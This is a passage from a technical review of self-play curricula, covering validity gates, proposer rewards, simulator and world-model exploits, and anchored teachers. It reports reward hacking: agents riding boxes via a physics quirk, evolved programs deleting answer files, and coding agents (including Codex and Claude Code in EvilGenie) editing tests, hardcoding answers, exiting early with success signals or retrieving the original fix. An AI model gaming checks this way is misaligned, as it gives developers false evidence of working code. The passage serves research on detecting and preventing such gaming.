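The gate admits every valid program, so a leakage of 40% gives a *J* of 0.6. Rad and colleagues proved that, with a fixed set of problems, training with a noisy checker makes the model worse only when *J* falls below 0. In self-play, the collapse came while *J* was still well above 0. Pu and colleagues suggest that faulty problems also change what the proposer writes next, which amplifies the damage. The comparison is loose, however, because the theory concerns errors in marking answers, whereas the leak admits faulty problems.

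Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for 150 steps, followed by 5% leakage. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate throughout. Oddly, the run with 5% leakage from the start finished at 0.668. Adding the leak later may be more harmful, but the difference could also be due to chance, since they report only one result for each setting. The exact thresholds are therefore uncertain, although a fall from 0.651 to 0.004 is far too large to dismiss.

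### Running out of problems behind a perfect gate

A strict gate kept training stable but not useful. Late in the run with no leakage, only about 0.7% of the proposer's output entered the training pool.

In the fully grounded run, learning was fast for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new problems. It slowed between steps 160 and 440, when the solver was mostly practising on stored problems, and then stagnated.

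Loosening the gate barely changed the share of usable proposals up to a leakage of 20%. The share rose only at leakage levels where training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that usable proposals were scarce because of a separate requirement that problems be suitably difficult for the solver.

This finding suggests that the proposer's reward matters more than Pu and colleagues' overall conclusion implies. As stated in the paper, the reward is 1 minus the solve rate, with no exception for problems the solver never solves, so an impossible problem earns the maximum. Absolute Zero, on which this loop is modelled, gives problems that are never solved a reward of 0. A proposer following the stated formula would learn to write problems that a difficulty filter then has to discard. A reward that peaked at medium difficulty might have left more usable problems, but Pu and colleagues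 didn't try one.

### Filtering the data or redesigning the reward

Many researchers have treated collapse as a problem of reward design, adding penalties for overconfidence, for example, or anchoring the model to an earlier version of itself. Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more. They report that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable under any of the rewards they tested, and that no reward can do this without one.

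The Python results support this, but the twin task complicates it. Without a gate, grounded solvers finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the untrained model's 0.53, while the self-consistency solvers collapsed. The test contained 150 expressions, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. That makes 0.58 hard to distinguish from the 0.60 of the weakest gated run. Changing only the solver's reward was therefore enough to prevent collapse on the Python task.

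Pu and colleagues reply that the small language needs no separate gate because it never gives an ambiguous output. That explains why grounded solvers collapsed in Python but not in the small language. But self-consistency solvers collapsed even in the small language, so the reward must matter too.

The claim that no reward works without a gate also rests on four ungated runs that all used the same formula for the proposer's reward. In Python, that formula favours the faults the gate removes. A program with a random output is nearly impossible to predict, so the proposer gets close to the maximum reward for it. Giving no reward for problems that are never solved would remove some of this incentive, but not all of it, because a program that prints one of two outputs at random can have a solve rate of one half.

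The other half of the claim, that a strict gate is enough, conflicts with Shafayat and colleagues' results. They used human-written problems, nearly all of which would have passed a validity check, yet the self-consistency reward still led to collapse on the DAPO collection. Those problems were harder for the model, so its majority answers were presumably wrong more often. Pu and colleagues' gated runs lasted at most 700 steps, on a task the model soon learned to do well. A gate can therefore make a self-consistency reward safe for a while if the solver's usual answer is right, but it doesn't fix the reward.

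*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that excluding problems with wrong majority answers from training stopped the collapse. This is also evidence for filtering, but the filter has to check the answers as well as the problems, which requires having the correct answers.

Others mainly blame the proposer's reward. The long, useless theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiments were valid, so a gate that tests only validity would have let them through. In Lean, a meaningless theorem can also pass such a gate if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion then follows from them and the compiler will accept a correct proof.

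However, training without a gate did much more damage than rewarding the proposer badly. The ungated Python runs lost nearly all their accuracy, while the solver in the theorem experiments still proved more theorems than one trained without self-play. The evidence therefore supports fixing the gate and the answer key first. After that, the proposer's reward has more influence on how long the solver keeps improving. Pu and colleagues say that their gate and Bailey and colleagues' Guide could work together.

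Later systems mostly use both. In Test-Time Self-Play, by Yoshiyama and colleagues, the proposer writes each reference program first, and the model then writes a clean problem statement and test inputs to fit it. This order makes a mismatch between the question and the answer key less likely. A filter rejects programs that crash, take too long, or give the same output for every test. Rejected problems never reach the solver, and the proposer receives a penalty of 0.5 for each one.

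The number of rejected problems fell during training, which suggests the proposer learned from the penalty to write fewer faulty ones. The solver's answers stayed varied over the 50 training steps. But Yoshiyama and colleagues never ran the system without the filter, without the penalty or with a self-consistency reward. Their success fits Pu and colleagues' advice to use a strict gate but doesn't show that the gate matters more than the reward.

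In *WIST* (2026), the proposer writes questions from web documents that the solver can't see. The system removes questions that break its rules and penalises the proposer for them. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions about videos. It takes its answers from the record of a running program and checks each question with code, so it needs no majority vote.

All these gates use something outside the model, but for a question about an ordinary photograph, there may be no program to run. *RISE* (2026) instead has the current solver judge whether each question makes sense and whether the majority answer is correct, which keeps the proposer from earning a high reward merely by confusing the solver. However, the solver is then judging its own answers, and it may well approve a wrong one as the key if it firmly believes it.

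## Agents that exploit errors in the simulator

A gate that admits only valid tasks can't stop a learner from earning reward in unintended ways, because simulators simplify physics and tests cover only part of what their designers had in mind. Generated curricula are especially exposed because people look at few of the tasks.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues shows how much an autocurriculum can teach and how it comes to depend on a simulator's quirks. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent could move in any direction, turn, grip the nearest object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

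A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team received any reward during that period. At each step after that, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite.

The table shows roughly how many games the agents had played when each strategy appeared. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues.

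| Strategy | Games played |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the forts ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every spare box before building | 458 million |

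Baker and colleagues had expected the strategies to end with the locked ramps. The agents then played another 270 million games before surfing appeared.

### How a seeker rides a box

An agent can still climb a locked ramp. The seeker drags a box to the edge of the arena, sets it beside the ramp, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grips the box and pushes itself towards the fort. The box slides along with the seeker on top, high enough to see over the walls and jump in.

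Agents can move a box while standing on it because the simulator lets them push themselves without touching the ground. Gripping the box attaches the agent to it, so the same force moves both. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because pushing the crate forwards would push them backwards. The simulated force moves the agent without an opposite force on anything else.

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes they weren't using. This was only a partial defence, because teams of one or two often ran out of time, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to do this. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a hider working alone.

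### Running away and throwing out the ramps

Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced OpenAI's descriptions of three exploits besides surfing. Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Others pushed ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

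*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, gives more detail about the runaways. The earliest arena had no boundary, so hiders could use their head start to carry a wall away and stay behind it for the rest of the game. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, while OpenAI writes that hiders learned to do this only in rare cases. The designers added outer walls and a penalty of 10 points for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square.

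A milder form of the tactic remained in some of the published experiments. When a single hider faced a single seeker in an arena without walls, the hider learned to run away with a box as a moving shield. Only two strategies appeared in those runs instead of six, so a simple trick can also stop an autocurriculum from producing new strategies.

In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects out of the arena, so agents gained nothing by throwing out the ramps. They left surfing in the main game and suggested environments without such loopholes as a topic for future research.

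### Little advantage on other tasks

To find out what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tests in the same simulator. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had previously earned reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tests. In one, the agent had to find and lock a box, then return to where it started. In another, it had to lock four boxes in an order it could discover only by trying. In the third, it had to place boxes on marked sites.

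On the fourth test, counting boxes as they disappeared behind a wall, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. On the last, building a shelter round a cylinder, they reached the same score as agents that started from scratch but took longer, even though they had already built forts over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to separate them.

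They also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. Agents from later stages were better at returning to their starting point, with those from the last stage scoring 20% higher than those from the first. But the stage made little difference on the tests that involved moving objects into place, where agents that had never used a tool did about as well as agents that had learned to surf.

Baker and colleagues describe the game's possible strategies as bounded and think agents are unlikely to get past the sixth stage.

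### Was box surfing a failure?

There is a good case that surfing wasn't a failure. No rule forbade it, and it did what an autocurriculum should do by giving the hiders a new problem, which they then partly solved. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected surfing but found it exciting. The agents' memory for their starting point also kept improving through the last two stages, so the extra training wasn't wasted.

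However, surfing on boxes would be useless under ordinary mechanics, and so would the defence of locking spare boxes to stop agents riding them. The other four of the six stages don't depend on the quirk. About three-quarters of the 458 million games came after the last of those four had emerged. Baker and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that competition can teach "physically grounded" skills, but the two surfing stages don't support that claim.

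Surfing is a success if the training is meant to demonstrate that competing agents keep finding new strategies, but a failure if it is meant as a curriculum for a robot. Designers could have fixed that failure by making the simulator apply an opposing force to whatever an agent was standing on.

### Why competition favours exploits

Competition makes exploits more likely because each good defence removes an ordinary way of winning. Once the hiders were locking the ramps away, the seekers could no longer climb straight into a fort, and surfing was one of the few ways left for them to earn more reward.

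Competition also gives agents a reason to keep the exploit. An agent working alone may already earn the maximum reward without the exploit, but in a contest one side's gain is the other's loss, so any advantage helps until the opponents find an answer. They may never find one, as when a hider runs away forever. If they do, their answer is another skill that depends on the error. This is only an argument, because Baker and colleagues didn't compare how often agents found exploits with and without opponents.

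A teacher can exploit the rules too. Dharna and colleagues describe a failed attempt to use PAIRED on a simulated robot, in which the teacher could change the resistance in the robot's joints during an episode. PAIRED's reward assumes that the protagonist and antagonist face the same task, but the teacher applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how the teacher told the two agents apart, but the agents may have moved differently enough for it to identify them from the robot's position. A teacher can't treat the agents differently in this way if it has to finish the level before either one starts.

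More capable learners can also find errors that earlier ones missed, so a simulator that was reliable for weak learners may fail as a curriculum makes them stronger. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that seemed to have solved a hard task in the game NetHack, reaching a character called the Oracle several levels down in the dungeon. It was credited with success in 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. The agent ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made nearby creatures change appearance at random, and the reward program counted any neighbour that looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this exploit.

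### Free energy in digital evolution

Agents can exploit simulator errors even without competition. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolving programs and simulated creatures exploited errors while working towards a fixed goal.

In one experiment, researchers evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution shrank the robots to a few cells, which made the steps so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force. By repeating this, the robots vibrated quickly across the ground, using energy that the simulation error created.

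The researchers set a larger minimum body size, changed how the simulator chose its time step, and increased the damping when a robot touched the ground. Each change blocked part of the exploit. They could make these changes only because they had watched the robots move, since the distance travelled alone would have looked like a good result.

Karl Sims had a similar problem in the 1990s with simulated swimmers. His simulator calculated motion with a simple method that was accurate only for slow movements. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which built up errors that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. After Sims corrected this and other faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. An exploit can therefore prevent training from finding useful behaviour that it would otherwise have found.

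### Winning only inside a learned game

A world model is harder to correct than a physics simulator. Programmers can fix a faulty line of the simulator's code, but a world model has errors wherever the recordings it learned from were sparse.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a world model. The task, taken from the video game Doom, is to survive fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

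"World Models" first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the agent was about to die. A very small controller then learned to survive in the version of the game these networks predicted, which replaced the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. This is not possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons: the model was only approximate, especially in situations that random play had rarely reached, and the controller received the model's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find movements that steered the predictions.

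They addressed this by making the model less predictable. The model gives a probability for each possible next frame, and a setting called the temperature determines how randomly it chooses among them. A trick that depends on one precise prediction is less reliable at a higher temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The scores are averages ± standard deviations.

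| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than random in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, they scored higher in the real game than in the model, because the noise had made the model harder than the game. With more noise than that, the controllers had too little to learn from.

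The top row needs a different explanation from the vanishing fireballs. A longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), reports that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, because the model no longer predicted the rarer frames in which a fireball appears. The controller had therefore trained on a trivial task, which is degeneracy in the world model rather than an exploit by the agent.

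Choosing the temperature with the highest score in the model would have given the lowest score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose 1.15 only by testing in the real game, which a world model is supposed to make less necessary.

A teacher that selects generated worlds by solve rate could reinforce such exploits. Suppose an agent always fails in one world, then starts learning to make the fireballs vanish. As its solve rate there rises from 0 towards 1, it passes through one half, where learnability is highest. The teacher would then choose that world for extra practice just as the agent was learning the exploit.

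### Can a better model remove the problem?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt it. Let *J*(π) be the average score of policy π in the real environment and *Ĵ*(π) its score in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*Ĵ*(π) > *Ĵ*(π′) but *J*(π) < *J*(π′)

In Doom, a policy π might score higher in the model by making fireballs vanish, while π′ scores higher in reality by dodging them. The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, a model can avoid such a reversal only if it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or if the model or reality gives every policy the same score. Making the model's predictions more accurate doesn't guarantee either condition.

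The result shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference in real scores will matter. With a looser definition that allows a small tolerance, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan in the model without a serious reversal.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent that planned only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. On a task where a jointed arm has to swing itself upright, the scores the agent's model predicted were close to the real ones, and the paper found little sign that the agent exploited the model's errors. That was one simple task, though, and many useful tasks need longer predictions.

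### Robots trained on generated video

Recent world models generate video of what a robot's camera would show after each movement. They are attractive for training because practice on physical robots is slow and can break things. But a model that generates convincing video can still get the physics wrong.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical error, in which the generated video shows a successful grasp but the same movements fail in reality. If training counts the generated grasp as a success, it reinforces movements that don't work. These errors grow as the video gets longer because the video model builds each new stretch on frames it generated earlier. They also become more common as training changes the robot's behaviour, since the video model learned from recordings of the old behaviour.

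WoVR addresses both causes. The model always receives the first real frame of the episode, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some practice episodes begin just before a point where the robot tends to fail, so the model has less to predict before reaching it. Partway through training, the system records 1,000 attempts by the improved robot and trains the model on them.

The team tested this on LIBERO, a set of tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects in a conventional simulator. The simulator stood in for reality. Every method started with a controller trained on one demonstration per task, and could use 2,500 LIBERO episodes for each group of tasks.

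| Training | Success on all tasks | Success on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| An earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

The earlier method improved on average but gained nothing on the longest tasks, where prediction errors have the most time to build up. We would expect this if errors in the model were limiting the method. But WoVR also used a better video generator, so we can't tell from these figures how much of its advantage came from preventing exploits.

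Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward when the generated video looks unreliable. They trained a detector by generating video for movements a robot had actually made and comparing it with the real recording. The detector gives each short stretch of new video a score *H*, where higher means less reliable, and the reward becomes

*R̂* = (1 − α*H*) × *R*

When *H* is 0.5, a success in the model earns half the usual reward if α is 1, and 85% of it if α is 0.3. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that couldn't update its world model during training. The best value of α varied between groups, because a heavy penalty also discards useful practice.

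On two tasks with a physical robot, the success rate rose from 67.5% to 80%. Each method had only 40 attempts, so the difference is five successes, and Chen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The agent may also learn to exploit the detector, which reduces the reward only for errors it can recognise, so training could still favour movements that produce convincing but false video.

Training on generated video can also make a robot worse. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) repeated an earlier method that alternates between improving the world model and improving the robot. On an object-rotation task, success fell from 59% to 46% after one round and 14% after two, with 100 attempts at each stage. This method trained the robot to copy selected examples rather than maximise a reward, so it isn't clear that the robot was exploiting the model. It may simply have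 copied movements that worked only in the video.

*PlayWorld* (2026) describes the same risk under reinforcement learning, where mismatches between the model and reality can make performance rise in the model while it falls in the real world. To address this, it trains the world model on large amounts of data from robots playing with objects by themselves, which covers more of the contacts and mistakes that demonstrations leave out. Its robots improved in the real world. Designers can therefore reduce the risk of exploitation, but they can only reliably tell whether they have done so by testing outside the model.

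### Passing the tests without doing the task

For a language model that writes code, the simulator is a computer with a set of tests, and the exploits are ways of passing the tests without doing the intended task. Evolved programs did this long before language models. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that repaired faulty programs by evolving changes to them. When it was applied to a program that sorted lists, it made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because the test checked only that no numbers were out of order. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and the grader then gave full marks to everything.

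Developers now build coding environments automatically and in large numbers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a pipeline finds a reported fault in a public software project, along with the change that fixed it, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The agent has to repair the fault and earns the reward if its code passes hidden tests that fail without the fix. Known ways of gaming these tests include altering them, writing code that recognises their inputs, and ending the program early with a signal that reports success.

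An agent may also look for the original fix. The pipeline usually copies the project's whole history before restoring the old version, so the fix can still be in the copy. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds that agents can retrieve it from the internet. Better tests won't catch this, because the copied fix is correct. The agent is rewarded for searching instead of programming, so the environment has to block access to the fix.

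In other cases the tests are too weak. *The Verification Horizon* points out that automatic pipelines can ensure that the tests run and distinguish the faulty program from the fixed one, but not that the tests match the written task. Training reinforces any wrong solutions the tests accept and discourages any correct ones they reject.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of detecting when coding agents game their tests. They put programming problems in an environment where agents could easily edit the tests or write the expected answers into their code. Two of the commercial agents they tried, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, explicitly gamed the tests in some cases. A language model acting as judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and extra tests hidden from the agent added little. Because they designed the environment to make gaming easy, the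 experiment is better evidence about detection than about how often agents game tests in ordinary training.

Gaming is easier to measure when researchers know where the loopholes are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains coding models with a grader that has known gaps and checks their work with a stricter grader that never affects the reward. If the pass rate rises on the first grader but not on the second, the models are learning to game the first one. Neither approach can reveal a loophole that the researchers haven't thought of.

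A proposer can also exploit a grader's errors. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The system sorted the puzzles into an archive with one place for each combination of skills, and aimed to fill as many places as possible. In one experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described simple puzzles as requiring several advanced skills. The labelling model copied these descriptions, and the archive filled with what looked like a wide variety of problems.

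The developers fixed this by showing the labeller only the solution's code, without the writer's comments. The labeller then had to judge what the code did, although, as a language model, it could still misread the code.

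## Steering a curriculum with outside problems, data or judgement

Solve rates don't show which skills are worth learning, so many recent systems steer the teacher with something the training loop didn't produce. Bailey and colleagues, for example, gave their proposer unproved theorems and wrote a rubric for the Guide.

### Working towards problems the model can't solve

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) started with 601 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. They used the 146 that a seven-billion-parameter coding model still couldn't solve in 100 attempts after several ordinary training runs, and called them goalposts.

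The proposer reads a goalpost and writes an easier version, called the lemma. The lemma enters the training pool only if its solve rate is between 0.3 and 0.7. The proposer then writes a harder version of the lemma, called the lift, without seeing the goalpost again. For a lift with a solve rate *p* between 0.1 and 0.5, the reward is

*r* = 10*p* × ((1 − *p*)/0.9)⁹

This value is 1 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.03 when *p* is 0.5, so it strongly favours hard problems. In one goalpost, a traveller in iron armour crosses a grid and gets stuck beside any magnet, and the program has to find the most cells he can reach from a single starting cell. The lemma removes the magnets, and the task is to find the largest connected open area in a maze. The lift adds diagonal connections.

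On 216 newer problems, the GASP models solved 33.7% within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for the published Absolute Zero model and 33.1% for a model trained directly on the real problems. The lead over Absolute Zero is five or six problems and is probably overstated, because Jana and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each GASP run by its score on those same problems, while Absolute Zero's developers chose theirs using a range of tests.

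The goalposts provide better evidence. Three GASP runs solved six, three and three of them, for a total of 11 different problems. The Absolute Zero model and a model trained only on the goalposts solved none. GASP's successes were fragile, since a problem counted as solved if one attempt in 100 passed, and a later checkpoint often failed it again. But when Jana and colleagues skipped the lemma and had the proposer generate hard problems directly, three runs solved only two goalposts between them, which suggests that the lemma matters.

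GASP also rejects any proposal whose embedding is too similar to an earlier one. Without this filter, some runs collapsed into repetition even with the goalposts.

### Rewarding measured progress

GASP's proposer still earns its reward from solve rates. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, reward the teacher for how much its problems help. Their system, SOAR, uses mathematics problems that a three-billion-parameter Llama model failed in all of 128 attempts. The teacher writes sets of 64 questions with answers. A copy of the student trains on each set for ten steps and then attempts a sample of the hard problems. Every question in set *X* earns the same reward:

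*R*(*X*) = accuracy after training on *X* − accuracy before

The student then returns to its earlier state. If recent rewards average more than one percentage point, the system keeps the best-trained copy as the new starting point. The teacher never sees the hard problems, so it can learn about them only through the reward.

The team tested the student on unseen problems that the original model had also failed in all 128 attempts. A student trained directly on hard problems from the MATH benchmark solved 9.6% of the test problems within 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while giving direct training four times as many attempts per problem raised it by 2.8. On a second benchmark, HARP, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points.

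Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with the same procedure but rewarded them for questions of moderate difficulty. These teachers helped less on average, and one of the three produced little or no progress. Their questions were also much less varied, with a Vendi score of 10.8 in samples of 128 questions, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for progress. Rewarding progress therefore preserved variety even without a penalty for repetition.

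A language model used as a judge found that 63% of SOAR's questions were well posed but only 33% had a fully correct answer. Teachers rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers 55% of the time, yet their questions helped students less. These results seem to conflict with the collapses that wrong answer keys caused in other self-play systems. SOAR's students may have avoided collapse because they practised on the generated questions only briefly and also trained on real problems with correct answers.

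### Rewarding the direction of training

SOAR has to train several copies of the student to calculate each reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the benefit of a problem without this trial training.

Training on a problem changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the solution. The gradient is a list showing how the loss would change with each parameter. Let *g* be the gradient for a proposed problem and *g*ref the gradient for a set of reference problems. One small training step of size η on the proposed problem reduces the loss on the reference problems by approximately

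η × ⟨*g*, *g*ref⟩

The angle brackets mean that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This product also grows when *g* merely gets longer, so CompassPlay divides it by the lengths of both lists. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

*r* = cos(*g*, *g*ref) = ⟨*g*, *g*ref⟩ / (‖*g*‖ × ‖*g*ref‖)

The reward is 1 if both kinds of training would move the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a model with two parameters, suppose *g* is (3, 4) and *g*ref is (1, 0). Their dot product is 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. If *g* were ten times as long, the dot product would be 30, but the cosine would still be 0.6.

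The main experiment repeated Absolute Zero's training on Python tasks and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer earned no credit for problems that the solver always or never solved. The table shows average scores on three coding tests and five mathematics tests.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
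|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Training with CompassPlay's reward scored 1.5 points higher than training with Absolute Zero's on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics. The coding gain is more reliable because, with three runs of each method, it is about 3.5 times its standard error, while the mathematics gain is only about 1.5 times. CompassPlay's runs also took longer because it calculates gradients, using 95 GPU-hours compared with Absolute Zero's 71. With 69 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay's lead was 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, so some of its advantage came from extra computing.

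For comparison, *CompassPlay* also reports a SOAR run that took 109 GPU-hours and ended below the untrained model on both kinds of test. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because it was a single run of a reconstruction that departed from the original recipe in five ways. The run does illustrate SOAR's main drawback, since each step needed 16 short training runs but produced at most four different rewards for 256 problems.

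### Copying the reference theorem

In a second experiment, CompassPlay's proposer learned to game its anchor. The task was to prove the 3,323 Lean theorems from Bailey and colleagues' study. There were no outside solutions, so the anchor came from the solver's own proofs. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new theorem. Its reward was the cosine similarity between the gradients for the two proofs.

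The easiest way to match a theorem's gradient is to submit the same theorem again. By iteration 75 with the cosine reward, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were near copies, sharing more than 80% of their tokens with the theorem in the prompt. With a reward for difficulty alone, fewer than 1% were near copies by iteration 40. At iteration 39, 77.5% of the theorems written for the cosine reward were identical to the original once theorem and variable names were standardised. These copies were valid, and the solver proved them in some attempts but not all, so a gate that tested only validity and difficulty would have admitted them.

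The fix was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor, 1 − *J*, where *J* is the share of distinct tokens that the two statements have in common. If they share 18 of 20 distinct tokens, *J* is 0.9 and the reward falls to a tenth. With this factor, near copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150.

The repaired system proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as the system with the difficulty reward proved in 150, using 40% less computing. By iteration 150, the repaired system had proved 2,031 theorems and the other 2,010, a difference of only 21 between single runs. Novelty alone did slightly worse than the difficulty reward, so the cosine probably helped. The novelty factor compares only wording, so a proposer might learn to restate the same theorem in different symbols. R-Zero's penalty for shared wording similarly missed differently worded questions that used the same method.

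The other anchored systems give the proposer less opportunity to copy. SOAR hides its hard problems from the proposer, and CompassPlay's coding version hides its reference set. GASP shows the proposer its goalposts, but the solver can't solve them, so an exact copy would fail the solve-rate check. Copying is a danger mainly when the proposer can see the reference problem and the solver can already solve it.

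### Documents, examples and lists of topics

Outside data can also supply the material for problems. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver has to answer without the passage, so the proposer has information that the solver lacks, even though they are the same model. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

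The questions became more demanding during training. An early proposer, given a passage about the solar system, asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the text stated. A later proposer described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked how far away the star was.

With a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, SPICE raised the average score on 11 tests from 35.8 to 44.9, while R-Zero reached 39.5. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. *WIST* draws on the open web instead of a fixed collection of documents. It builds a tree of topics within a subject, finds web pages for each branch, and uses the solver's results to decide which branches to explore next. It usually did better than systems with a fixed collection or no documents.

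Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added human examples to R-Zero. Their system, R-Few, puts zero to five example questions in each proposer prompt, drawn from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 (1% or 5% of a large public dataset). The solver also trains on these examples when their difficulty is suitable.

An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 on nine tests with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few's smaller pool and 56.7 with its larger one. A model trained on the whole dataset scored 56.0. Yu and colleagues observed that R-Zero's questions kept getting longer, which made them look more varied because a longer question contains more distinct pairs of words. R-Few avoided this form of gaming. The team didn't test the examples in the prompt separately from the solver's training on human problems, so it is unclear which produced the higher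 scores.

Even a list of topics can help steer a curriculum. In *Tool-R0*, the system first picks a subject area, a type of conversation, and the numbers of software tools and tool calls, using settings that a person has chosen. The proposer then writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct tool call. The paper reports that without such constraints its generators wrote repetitive, narrow tasks, and it calls explicit grounding "essential" to avoid collapse. It doesn't report a controlled comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown. With the constraints, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five tool-use tests rose from 24.9 to 47.8, slightly above the 46.1 of the best rival trained on a curated dataset.

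*Tool-R0* also suggests that when its smaller models stagnate early, a stronger outside model could diagnose the solver's repeated failures and supply the missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of strong teacher, a fixed 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the questions. It improved all four of the models they trained, but always by less than SPICE did. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.6 with this teacher and 46.3 with R-Zero. A stronger teacher is therefore not enough by itself, but the test doesn't show whether Tool-R0's proposal would work, because this teacher neither adapted to the solver nor diagnosed its mistakes.

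### A language model's sense of what is interesting

All these anchors favour particular problems or subjects, whereas *OMNI* (2023) looks for more general guidance. A learner can improve at endless trivial variations of a task, so a teacher needs to find tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. Nobody has a formula for "interesting", but language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing and may have learned what people find interesting. OMNI uses a language model to choose interesting tasks from those the learner could learn.

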